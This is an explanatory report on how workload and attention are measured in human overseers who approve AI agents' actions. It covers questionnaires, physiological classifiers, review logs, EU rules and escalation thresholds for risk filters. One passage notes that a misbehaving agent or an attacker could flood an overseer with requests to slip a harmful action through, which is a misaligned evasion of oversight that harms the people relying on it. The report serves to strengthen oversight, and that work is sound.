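The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) presented it after 16 experiments ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. After a task, people mark their answers on six lines, and researchers convert each mark into a rating out of 100. The table shows the ratings of a hypothetical overseer after two hours of answering approval prompts.

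| Scale | What the overseer rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task took | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were (a low rating means success) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
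| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The weights come from a second step. The overseer looks at every possible pair of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so each scale gets a weight from 0 to 5, and the weights always add up to 15. Then

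weighted score = Σ(rating × weight) ÷ 15

which is 990 ÷ 15 = 66 for this overseer. Many researchers skip the second step and average the six ratings. This "raw" score is 300 ÷ 6 = 50.

Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the raw and weighted versions. The raw version was more sensitive to differences in workload in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers could use either. But they shouldn't compare a raw score with a weighted one, since the same overseer can have a raw score of 50 and a weighted score of 66. Studies of desk work often drop the physical demand rating, which would raise this overseer's raw score from 50 to 58.

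Hart and Staveland report that the ratings took less than a minute and the weights no more than two minutes. According to NASA's manual, the combined score varies much less from person to person than a single rating of overall workload. The separate scales can also suggest a remedy. This overseer's main problem is time pressure, so overseeing fewer agents would probably help more than clearer prompts.

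### What counts as a high score

A NASA-TLX score of 50 or 66 is hard to interpret without other scores for comparison. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of a computer test that simulates cockpit work. People keep a target centred with a joystick, respond to warning lights, answer radio messages addressed to them and balance the fuel in several tanks. The easy conditions had a median of 3 events a minute and the hard ones 23.5. The mean NASA-TLX score was 25.3 in the easy conditions, with a range of 10 to 56, and 62.8 in the hard ones, with a range of 45 to 77. The ranges overlap, so a score of 50 could come from either condition.

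Watching patients' vital signs is closer to what an overseer of agents does. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires from four experiments in which anaesthetists and nurses judged patients' conditions from screens. If the questionnaire works, scores should rise when the task gets harder and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Participants reported more workload when they also had to do simple sums. Senior physicians scored about 8 points lower than those still in training, and men's and women's scores did not differ. This is good evidence that the scores track something real, although Said and colleagues note that a full validation would also compare them with objective signs of stress.

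With conventional monitors, participants' average workload score was 54.6. Said and colleagues compare this with a meta-analysis by Grier, in which monitoring tasks averaged 52.2 and driving a car averaged 41.5. However, Said and colleagues left out physical demand, so the match with other monitoring tasks is less close than it looks. If participants had rated physical demand at 10, their average would have been about 47.

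The highest average comes from *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (Seok, Cho and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 90 intensive care nurses at a hospital in Seoul.

| Work | Mean NASA-TLX score |
|---|---|
| Multitasking test, easy | 25.3 |
| Driving a car | 41.5 |
| Monitoring tasks of many kinds | 52.2 |
| Reading conventional patient monitors (five scales) | 54.6 |
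| Multitasking test, hard | 62.8 |
| Intensive care nursing | 75.2 |

None of these figures marks the point where workload becomes too high. Hart thought in 2006 that researchers were a long way from a "redline" that would apply across different tasks, because people rate a task partly by comparing it with what they did just before. Some researchers set their own thresholds. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) describes a tool that helps programmers manage their prompts, which users gave an average workload score of 21. The paper places scores from 10 to 29 in a "medium" range but concludes that the tool imposed only a light load. On the multitasking test, 21 would be below the average for the easy conditions.

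People also mean different things by workload. Hart and Staveland point out that one person's rating may reflect how difficult the task was and another's how hard they tried. The format also affects ratings, which were 7 points higher on a computer than on paper. But people who disagree about the numbers still tend to put tasks in the same order. An organisation would therefore do better to compare each overseer's scores with their own earlier ones than to set a limit of 60 for everybody. It could also have all its overseers first rate the same batch of approval prompts, much like the reference tasks Hart and Staveland recommend.

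### Low workload and missed dangers

Someone who approves every prompt without reading it might find the job easy and rate all six scales at 10, for a raw score of 10. One scale measures performance, but people who don't know what they missed will think they did well. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who left a silent defect in their code were usually confident in the solution. Even if the approver learned that they had missed every danger and changed their performance rating to 100, their score would rise only to 25, about the average for the easy multitasking test.

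Another problem is that the performance scale runs the opposite way from what many people expect. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports that some participants noticed this only after completing several tasks. If the hypothetical overseer misread the scale and marked 70 instead of 30, their raw score would rise from 50 to 57.

In the patient-monitoring experiments, people who answered correctly reported less workload than those who answered incorrectly. Participants had a few seconds to look at a screen and then had to recall what was on it, so they could probably tell when they were struggling, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a dangerous command gets no sign of having missed it. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the example of the careless approver.

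Boring work can also receive a high workload score. Hart cites research in which people rated the workload of dull watching tasks as extremely high. Staying alert when nothing happens is hard work, so an overseer who is still trying may report a heavy load, while one who has given up reports a light one. A manager who looked only at the scores might assign more agents to the overseer who has given up.

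People can also do well on a difficult task but find the workload unacceptable, as Hart points out. An organisation that measured only how many dangers its overseers caught might not notice the strain until the overseers started to make mistakes or left.

Seok and colleagues looked for a connection between workload and alarm fatigue, the hospital equivalent of approval fatigue. They cite estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false, so nurses can become insensitive to all of them. The nurses in their study averaged 28.6 out of 44 on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, but those with more alarm fatigue did not report significantly more workload (the correlation was 0.13).

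This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With 90 nurses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. The alarm questionnaire's reliability, which is how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, was also only 0.66, compared with 0.91 in the study that developed it. Nurses' workload also has many sources besides alarms, including physical work, and nurses who cared for three or more patients reported a higher workload than those who cared for two. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a workload questionnaire would reveal which overseers have stopped reading their prompts.

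### Ratings during the work

People usually fill in NASA-TLX after a task, when they have already forgotten much of it. Hart and Staveland explain that someone giving a rating has direct access only to their most recent experiences. An overseer who rates a whole day of reviews in the evening may mostly be rating the last hour.

One remedy is to ask a single question while people work. With Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a method from air traffic control, people rate their current workload from 1 to 5 every few minutes. On the Bedford scale, developed for pilots, they rate their spare capacity, and on the Rating Scale Mental Effort, they mark their effort on a single line. Such ratings can show when the load peaks but not what causes it, and each one interrupts the work, much like another approval prompt.

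In *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP recorded their tasks over four days and rated the mental load of each on a seven-point scale. After adjustment for the type and length of the task, ratings were about one point higher when developers used generative AI. This difference was larger than the 0.6 points between development work and collaborative work. But the developers chose when to use AI, and they may have turned to it for harder tasks. The study also took place in the second quarter of 2025, so their experience may differ from that of people who run several agents today.

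The same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort than working without it. Wu and colleagues found a similar tension when they surveyed developers. Agents reduced workload according to 83% of them and mental effort according to 72%. Yet half of all respondents reported a lower workload and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this demanding was reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), followed by tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%).

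Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may remember their work with AI as easier than it felt at the time. Both judgements could also be right. If an agent turns four hours of moderately hard work into one hour of very hard checking, a developer can truthfully rate that hour as more demanding and still say that the agent saved effort. For an overseer, how demanding the work is may matter more than the effort saved, especially if more checking fills the three free hours.

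### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

Researchers can measure workload without self-reports by giving people a simple second task alongside the main one and recording how well they do it. If the main task takes up more of their capacity, less is left for the second one, so they respond more slowly or miss more signals.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used this method with 20 computer science students. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button attached to their thumb in response. Meanwhile, they read six short pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. After each piece, they took a four-question quiz without the chatbot, then filled in NASA-TLX and answered one question about the task's difficulty.

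Students took 11.2% longer to press the button in the tasks where they had AI help. The difference was 12.7% while they read the code and 6.9% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing to the chatbot, because typing and pressing the button at the same time is hard. Neither questionnaire showed a significant difference in workload. Average quiz scores were almost the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI help and 3.23 without it.

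White and colleagues conclude that developers don't accurately perceive how much effort it takes to manage AI tools. The slower reactions are convincing evidence of extra effort, at least for students, but the claim about perception is less well supported. Students filled in the questionnaires after the quiz, so their ratings may reflect the quiz more than the reading. The researchers also had about 8,000 button presses but only 120 sets of ratings, so they could more easily have missed a small change in the ratings than in the reaction times. And the quiz was too easy to show whether the extra effort improved understanding, since students got full marks on about half of the tasks.

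About a quarter of the students let the AI's explanation replace their own reading of the code, according to their comments. One of them reported missing vital information while working through the chatbot's long answers.

Like a questionnaire, a second task fails to detect careless approvers. Someone who isn't reading the prompts has plenty of capacity left and will respond to the second task quickly. Reaction times are therefore most useful alongside a direct measure of performance, such as planted cases. A reviewer who reacts quickly but misses the planted dangers is probably inattentive or lacks the expertise, and a lighter load may not help. If a reviewer misses them and reacts slowly, overload is a more likely explanation.

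A vibrating motor is also harder to introduce in an office than a questionnaire, and the second task takes up some attention. The method is better suited to testing a new review tool or a larger number of agents than to monitoring people every day.

### Comparing tools for supervision

Several other recent studies have used NASA-TLX to compare ways of supervising machines. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people guided a group of robots by direct remote control or with an interface that took over much of the detailed steering. Average workload was 11.87 on a 21-point scale with remote control and 9.66 with the interface. The difference is equivalent to about 11 points out of 100, just under a third of the gap between the easy and hard conditions of the multitasking test. People using the interface still had to watch the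 group's shape and decide when to change commands, and they had the same time limit.

In *AgentStepper* (2026), developers looked for faults in software agents. Those who used an interactive debugger reported less workload on all three tasks than a control group, with the largest differences in frustration and in how successful they felt. Feeling more successful may not mean that they found more faults, because people who overlook a fault feel successful too. A company choosing between review tools should therefore check how many planted errors people catch with each one before picking the tool with the lowest workload score.

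People give all these scores after doing the work. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using AI agents to simulate people and forecast their scores. An organisation could then estimate the load of a review task before assigning it. But even a perfect forecast would only predict what people would report, so a task in which people are tempted to stop reading could look light.

### Surveys of "AI brain fry"

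*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. ITPro quotes its definition of brain fry as "mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity". Some respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue. The question was whether they had ever had it, so a yes could refer to a single afternoon or to every working day. Because the definition covers heavy use of AI as well as oversight, 14% isn't the rate among overseers.

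Bedard and colleagues also looked at oversight separately, and found that people whose AI tools needed a lot of it put 14% more mental effort into their work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026). This fits the idea that checking is tiring, but the survey can't show that oversight caused the difference. Bedard told Axios that brain fry was affecting people with a reputation as high performers, who may have had more demanding jobs to begin with. Surveying the same people before and after they started using agents would be a better test.

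Brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. Yet at Anthropic, engineers' agents write far more than those of marketing staff. The comparison of output comes from a single company, and the survey may have included few people from each occupation. But if the pattern holds, the volume of output alone is a poor guide to which overseers will feel worn out.

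## Measuring workload from the body and from behaviour

Unlike questionnaires and second tasks, sensors on or near the body can record continuously without the overseer having to do anything. But they measure workload only indirectly, through voltages, blood flow, pupil size or heartbeats, which also change for other reasons.

Sensors, like the other methods, can fail to separate an easy task from a lack of effort. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* distinguishes a task's demands from the effort a person puts into it, since a disengaged operator may put little effort into a very demanding task.

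### What each sensor records

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands. Theta (about 4 to 7 cycles a second) and alpha (8 to 12) have the clearest links to workload. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* (Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues, 2022) explains that theta over the front of the brain tends to rise when a task needs more deliberate control, while alpha generally falls in the areas the task uses. EEG responds within a fraction of a second, but single readings are so noisy that researchers average many of them.

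Fatigue raises frontal theta too, and alpha rises when people tire or their minds wander. In several driving studies, alpha even rose when drivers did a demanding mental task. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* reports that frontal theta increased as people had to remember more, but that alpha over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, did not change significantly.

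Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain carries. Under load, oxygenated haemoglobin typically rises and deoxygenated haemoglobin falls several seconds later, because blood flow lags behind brain activity. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, a 2025 study, cites evidence that activation drops again above a certain workload, possibly because people give up. A middling reading could therefore mean moderate load or overload. Head movements and blood flow in the scalp also disturb the signal. Even so, the studies reviewed in *The application of fNIRS in studies on occupational workload* (Gemmerich, Müller and Schaller, 2025) used fNIRS with professionals doing occupational tasks.

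Pupils widen within about a second when people think harder. They also react to light, which makes them harder to interpret when a reviewer switches between a dark terminal and a white web page. Nilsson and colleagues add that pupils stop widening, or shrink again, when a task becomes too hard to keep up with.

The cameras that measure pupils can also record blinks and fixations, the short pauses during which the eye takes in information. People blink less during visually demanding tasks but more during purely mental ones, and reviewing code is demanding in both ways, so blink rate is an ambiguous sign of a reviewer's workload. Fixations are also ambiguous, because they got shorter under load in simulated flying and driving, but researchers who study programmers often treat long fixations as a sign of difficulty.

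The heart tends to beat faster under load, and the intervals between beats vary less. A change in heart rate shows up within seconds, but measuring the variability reliably takes minutes. Breathing, movement and emotions such as anger or embarrassment also affect both. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* nevertheless describes heart sensors as relatively cheap and unobtrusive at work, which makes them among the more practical options.

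*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) covered 91 studies and counted how often each measure changed significantly with workload.

| Measure | Usual change as load rises | Studies with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Theta power | Rises | 75% |
| Alpha power | Falls | 59% |
| Pupil diameter | Rises | 79% |
| Blink rate | Falls if the load is visual | 71% |
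| Fixation duration | Falls in flying and driving | 73% |
| Heart rate | Rises | 67% |
| Variation between heartbeats (standard deviation) | Falls | 90% |

A measure can differ significantly between two groups of readings and still be a poor guide to how loaded one person is at a given moment, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. Half of the studies had 16 participants or fewer, and researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

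### How a workload classifier works

A classifier combines several of these measurements into a single estimate. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues built one for 12 students finishing their training as air traffic controllers in Toulouse.

Measuring workload starts with finding each person's baseline, because measurements differ far more between people than between easy and hard work. Aricò and colleagues adjusted the frequency bands to each student's own alpha rhythm. They then recorded nine EEG channels while the student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic, and used the two recordings as labelled examples. Other researchers take their labels from NASA-TLX scores.

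Software cut the recordings into two-second windows, corrected for blinks, and discarded windows that contained other interference. For each remaining window it calculated the power in the theta and alpha bands at different electrodes. These values are the features, f₁, f₂ and so on. Training selects the useful features and gives each a weight w, so that the score

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

is high for windows from hard traffic and low for windows from easy traffic. The constant b shifts all the scores up or down. The researchers also chose a threshold for each student, above which the system would treat workload as high.

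The researchers divided the calibration data into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. On average, it classified 75% of the windows correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This may overstate how well it detects workload. A new window started every eighth of a second, so neighbouring windows shared about 94% of their signal. Unless the researchers kept neighbours in the same part, some of the test signal was also in the training data. The easy and hard recordings were also separate blocks, so anything else that changed between them, such as posture, could have helped the classifier tell them apart.

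During the actual work, the system averaged the score over the previous 30 seconds. After a sudden jump in load, such an average takes about 15 seconds to move halfway to its new level. In that time, a reviewer who spends five seconds on each approval prompt would have answered three.

Suppose an overseer is overloaded 10% of the time, and a classifier is right 75% of the time whether or not they are overloaded. Of 1,000 readings, 100 would be taken while the overseer was overloaded. The classifier would correctly flag 75 of these and wrongly flag 225 of the other 900, so three quarters of its warnings would be false.

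### New days, people and tasks

According to *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task* (2014), most earlier classifiers had been trained and tested on the same person, doing the same task at the same time. An employer would need a classifier that still works a week after it was trained.

*Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to estimate workload from brain activity. Fifteen volunteers did a simulated cockpit task at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart. Teams could train their entries on data from the first two sessions and had to identify the difficulty level in the third. The best of ten valid entries was right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, and three did no better than chance. Some of the worst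 entries had performed very well when their teams trained them on one of the first two sessions and tested them on the other.

The 54% isn't directly comparable with the controllers' 75%, because three levels are harder to tell apart than two. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, the controllers' classifier scored 50% and the contest winner about 31%. The tasks and equipment also differed, so the change of day doesn't explain the whole gap.

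Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface*, state that workload classifiers trained on one task do not generalise well to others, and that attempts to fix this have only partly succeeded. *Evaluation of a New Lightweight EEG Technology for Translational Applications* (2022) reports one success. Given 40 seconds of signal, a system calibrated on simple laboratory tasks reached an AUC above 0.8 on a different task, as good as one calibrated on the person's work in that task. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random high-load example above a random low-load one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result depended on choosing suitable calibration tasks.

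More comfortable equipment is being developed. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* (2026) reports that sensors worn in the ear distinguished low from high workload with over 70% accuracy during mental arithmetic and finger tapping. These tasks are not much like judging whether an agent should delete a file.

### Changing the task when load is high

Aricò and colleagues also connected their classifier to the controllers' radar display. When the classifier detected high workload, the display hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, suppressed alarms that weren't critical and highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio. Each student completed two 15-minute scenarios, one with this help available and one without.

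The help switched on more often in the hard part of the scenario than in the easy part. When it was available, the students responded significantly faster (p = 0.045) and their EEG workload score in the hard part was lower. Their NASA-TLX scores were also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068).

The study shows that such a system can work in a realistic simulator, but the evidence of a benefit is thin. None of its seven comparisons had a p-value below about 0.007, the threshold under a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Faster responses also don't show that the controllers made fewer mistakes.

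A more basic problem is that nobody tested the same help without the EEG. Hiding irrelevant aircraft might speed people up whenever it is done, and a rule that hid them when traffic was heavy might have worked just as well. An experiment would have to compare EEG-triggered help with such a rule to show that the brain signal adds something.

Other researchers have worked on the opposite problem, boredom. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) describes a system that uses EEG and eye tracking to estimate how alert a controller is, and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. An overseer of reliable agents might need something closer to this, since they would spend much of their time watching work go well.

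### Brain signals from people checking AI output

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded EEG while 27 people checked an AI model's descriptions of images. Each participant looked at an image for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and judged whether the sentence matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly.

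When people caught an error, their brains began responding differently to the wrong word within about a tenth of a second. A classifier could tell these words from correct ones with an AUC of 0.94 when trained on the same person, and 0.86 on a new person. For errors that people missed, its AUC was about 0.5, little better than guessing.

If that holds up, EEG can detect the errors a reviewer has noticed, which the reviewer could report by pressing a button, but not the ones they missed. However, the classifier also failed to tell caught errors from missed ones, which should have been easy if missed errors produced brain activity similar to that for correct words. Participants missed only about seven errors each, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from.

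Studies of programmers conflict on whether AI help raises or lowers mental workload. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), students in Bari and Copenhagen did one 20-minute coding task with an AI assistant and one without. Among the 60 students with EEG and eye-tracking data, the ratio of theta to alpha power in the EEG was lower with AI, which suggests less mental effort. The difference was clear in the first task but absent in the second. Heart rate variability and sweating, measured in 34 of the students, did not differ significantly with and without AI.

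In the second task, students blinked more when they had AI help. Burelli and colleagues interpret this as lower load too, since people blink less when they read demanding material. But the research that Nilsson and colleagues review also links more blinking to harder mental work, so the increase could reflect either lower or higher load.

White and colleagues, by contrast, found that students with AI help reacted more slowly to a vibrating motor and missed more of its vibrations (7%, compared with 3% without help). Both results can be right, because White's students had to understand existing code, so the chatbot gave them more to read, while the students in Bari and Copenhagen could let the AI do some of the writing. An overseer's work is more like the reading task, but neither experiment involved supervising several agents.

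The effects were also small compared with the differences between people. In the study by Burelli and colleagues, AI use and task order together explained about 2% of the variation in the theta-alpha ratio. An employer who saw one developer's reading would learn almost nothing about whether the developer was using AI, let alone how well the developer was checking its work.

Tools that bring such measurements into everyday programming are at an early stage. *Using CognitIDE to Capture Developers' Cognitive Load via Physiological Activity* (2025) describes a code editor plug-in that links eye, brain, heart and skin signals to the code on screen. Four people had tried it. *GazeCopilot* (2025) uses eye movements to guess when a programmer is struggling and includes that guess in a prompt asking an AI to make the code more readable. Its preset thresholds may suit some people's eyes much better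 than others'.

### More effort without better decisions

Even a perfect workload sensor wouldn't measure the quality of a review. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 37 students as they reviewed six fixes to a program. The researchers labelled fixes as high or low priority at random, regardless of quality.

Students put significantly more visual effort into reviewing fixes labelled high-priority, and rated them as better. But the label made no significant difference to whether they accepted a fix. When asked, they did not report that priority had influenced them, so eye tracking picked up a change that they hadn't noticed.

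The link between bodily signals and performance can also disappear when the work changes. In a study by Burelli and colleagues, students who had stronger bursts of sweating early in the tasks were less likely to do well, but only when they worked without AI. A company that learned to recognise struggling programmers from such signals before it introduced agents might find that the signals no longer helped afterwards.

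Low workload readings are also hard to interpret. A reading could be low because the reviewer is an expert who sees at a glance that a command is safe, because the reviewer is tired and approves everything, or because the agent needs little supervision. To tell these apart, an organisation needs to know what the reviewer did.

### Records that the review tool already keeps

Most review software can record how long each decision takes, whether the reviewer opened the details, and how often somebody later reverses an approval. Recording these measures costs far less than EEG and needs no calibration session.

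Time per decision is most informative when it is very short, since nobody can read a 1,000-word change in 20 seconds. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have stepped away. Experienced reviewers are also faster for good reasons, so it is better to compare each reviewer's times with their own earlier times on similar cases than with other reviewers' times.

Recording whether a reviewer opened the details has a similar weakness. If a command's effects appear only in an expandable log, a reviewer who never expands it can't have checked them, but opening the log doesn't mean reading it. In scalex.dev's browser game, the line that revealed the threat players missed most often was visible just above the prompt.

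The records also leave out checking that happens elsewhere, such as running the code or asking a colleague. Burelli and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent 22% of their time verifying an AI assistant's suggestions, and most of that work did not appear in the usual statistics on how many suggestions people accept.

Reversals come closest to measuring quality, but they arrive late and, like Anthropic's revert rates, count only mistakes that somebody noticed. They are also rare, so a monthly count can double by chance. A reviewer who makes 200 approvals a month and has 1% of them reversed would average two reversals a month, but would have four or more in about 14% of months even if nothing had changed.

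Reviewers may also change their habits once they know what the software counts. If a manager sets a minimum of 30 seconds per decision, reviewers can wait 30 seconds without reading. Planted cases are harder to pass without reading, so an organisation could use the software's records to decide whose reviews to test with planted cases more often, rather than to judge anyone.

### Estimating load from the situation

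In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose estimating workload from a person's surroundings, without measuring the person at all. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat system and also has to review cybersecurity alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. The submarine's systems already record what is happening on board, and software could use those records to estimate how busy the crew is.

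Under the proposed rules, load is high if a torpedo is in the water, the crew is tracking more than 15 nearby contacts, or the submarine has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. Load is low during training. When load is high, the system would send the technician fewer low-value alerts.

Nobody has yet tested whether these rules predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues call the connection a hypothesis and note that the thresholds still need calibrating. The method also produces one estimate for the whole room, so a technician at the end of a long watch gets the same score as one who has just arrived.

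The idea would be easy to try with software agents. A review tool can track the number of running agents, the number of waiting prompts and how long the overseer has worked without a break. But some of these numbers would be risky to rely on. If a flood of requests made the system hide the less urgent ones, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could create the flood to get a harmful action past the overseer. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals, such as how often the display changes, because an adversary may be able to influence them.

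### Privacy and the law

Sensors used to measure workload also collect other information. Heart rate responds to anger and embarrassment as well as to mental effort, and a long recording may reveal poor sleep or illness. An employer could use such recordings to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Employees may find it hard to refuse monitoring, so their consent is a weak safeguard. Click records are less intimate, but they can show what a person does in every minute of the working day.

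Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18, in the Act's preamble, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as an emotion, and gives the example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A system that only detects when an overseer is tired should therefore fall outside the ban.

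The recital doesn't mention mental workload. A score for how hard someone is concentrating seems closer to fatigue than to the emotions the recital lists, which include anger, embarrassment and satisfaction. A system that inferred frustration, one of the six NASA-TLX scales, from a person's heartbeat or face would be much harder to defend. The safety exception might cover some overseers, but an employer that mainly wanted faster reviews could hardly rely on it.

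Systems outside the ban still face other rules. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 under the revised timetable. EU data protection law already applies to click records that can be linked to a person. It sets stricter conditions for health data, and heart and brain recordings can easily become health data.

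## Choosing which cases a person should see

An organization that knows how busy its overseers are must still decide which actions to send them. If they use their limited attention on approving file listings, they have less left for reviewing a database deletion. The usual solution is a filter that gives each action a risk score, lets actions below a threshold through and escalates the rest to a person.

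### Where to set the threshold

Each escalation costs R, the reviewer's time plus the delay. If the action turns out to be safe, R is the price of a false alarm. A dangerous action that gets through costs M. A reviewer with hit rate h prevents only that share of the damage, so an escalation is worth its cost when the probability of danger exceeds

threshold = R ÷ (h × M)

If a review costs $2 and a miss costs $2,000, it pays to send a perfect reviewer any case with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Fewer cases are worth sending to a worse reviewer. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous cases early in a session, which would raise the threshold to about 0.6%, and 5% after 50 or more prompts, which would raise it to 2%. Sending fewer cases may also improve the catch rate, so an organisation has to choose the threshold and the catch rate together.

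*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. At the end of a task, the junior should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the penalty for escalating and L the penalty for an error. If the senior is right 95% of the time and the penalty for escalating is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the junior should escalate whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the senior is right only 60% of the time, the cut-off falls to 55%.

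Agents that decide when to escalate have thresholds that nobody chose. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the implicit thresholds of two models in the same family, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, differed by 38 percentage points. A company that switches models could therefore send its overseers far more or far fewer cases without changing any other setting. Telling the models what errors and reviews cost, and giving them more time to reason, brought their decisions close to optimal. However, the tests used yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and few companies know what a missed error would cost them.

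A threshold based on costs can also flag more actions than the reviewers have time to read. If 300 actions exceed it and they can read 100, the best they can do is choose the 100 where review is expected to prevent the most damage.

### Why most alerts are false

When dangerous actions are rare, most of a filter's alerts are false, as are most of a human reviewer's. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a filter with a hit rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags about 9 of the dangerous actions and about 100 of the 9,990 safe ones. The reviewer gets about 109 alerts, of which about one in twelve is real.

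At a minute each, the alerts still take less than two hours to review, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000 actions. The filter also raises the proportion of dangerous actions among those the reviewer sees from 0.1% to about 8%, which may help, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The main way to raise that proportion further is to reduce false alarms, because halving the false alarm rate would remove 50 false alerts, while a perfect hit rate would add only one real alert.

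Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code's auto mode show the trade-off. Its fast first stage misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of safe ones. Adding a slower second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If a person reviewed every flag in the example above, using the fast stage alone would catch about one more dangerous action than using both stages, but would require 809 more reviews. At $2 a review, the extra reviews are worth paying for to prevent a $2,000 loss only if the reviewer is nearly certain to recognise the danger. The miss rates come from just 52 real cases, so the cost of the extra catch is very uncertain.

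All this depends on a risk score that ranks actions well, and a model's apparent confidence can be a poor risk score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested several ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should check. With enough human time to check 20% of the answers, choosing them by scores based on the models' output caught 7–25% of the models' confident errors, while choosing at random would have caught about 20%. Using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, caught 26–40%, which still left most of the confident errors unreviewed.

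### A reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan models a reviewer who gets worse as the escalations add up. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. After that, each review lowers the hit rate by 2 percentage points, from 100% to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, a reviewer who has done 45 reviews is 20 past the limit and has a hit rate of 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 60%. After 65 reviews, the hit rate is 20%.

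Turan applied this to 125 actions a coding agent might take, using risk scores from fixed rules and a language model, and varied the escalation threshold.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

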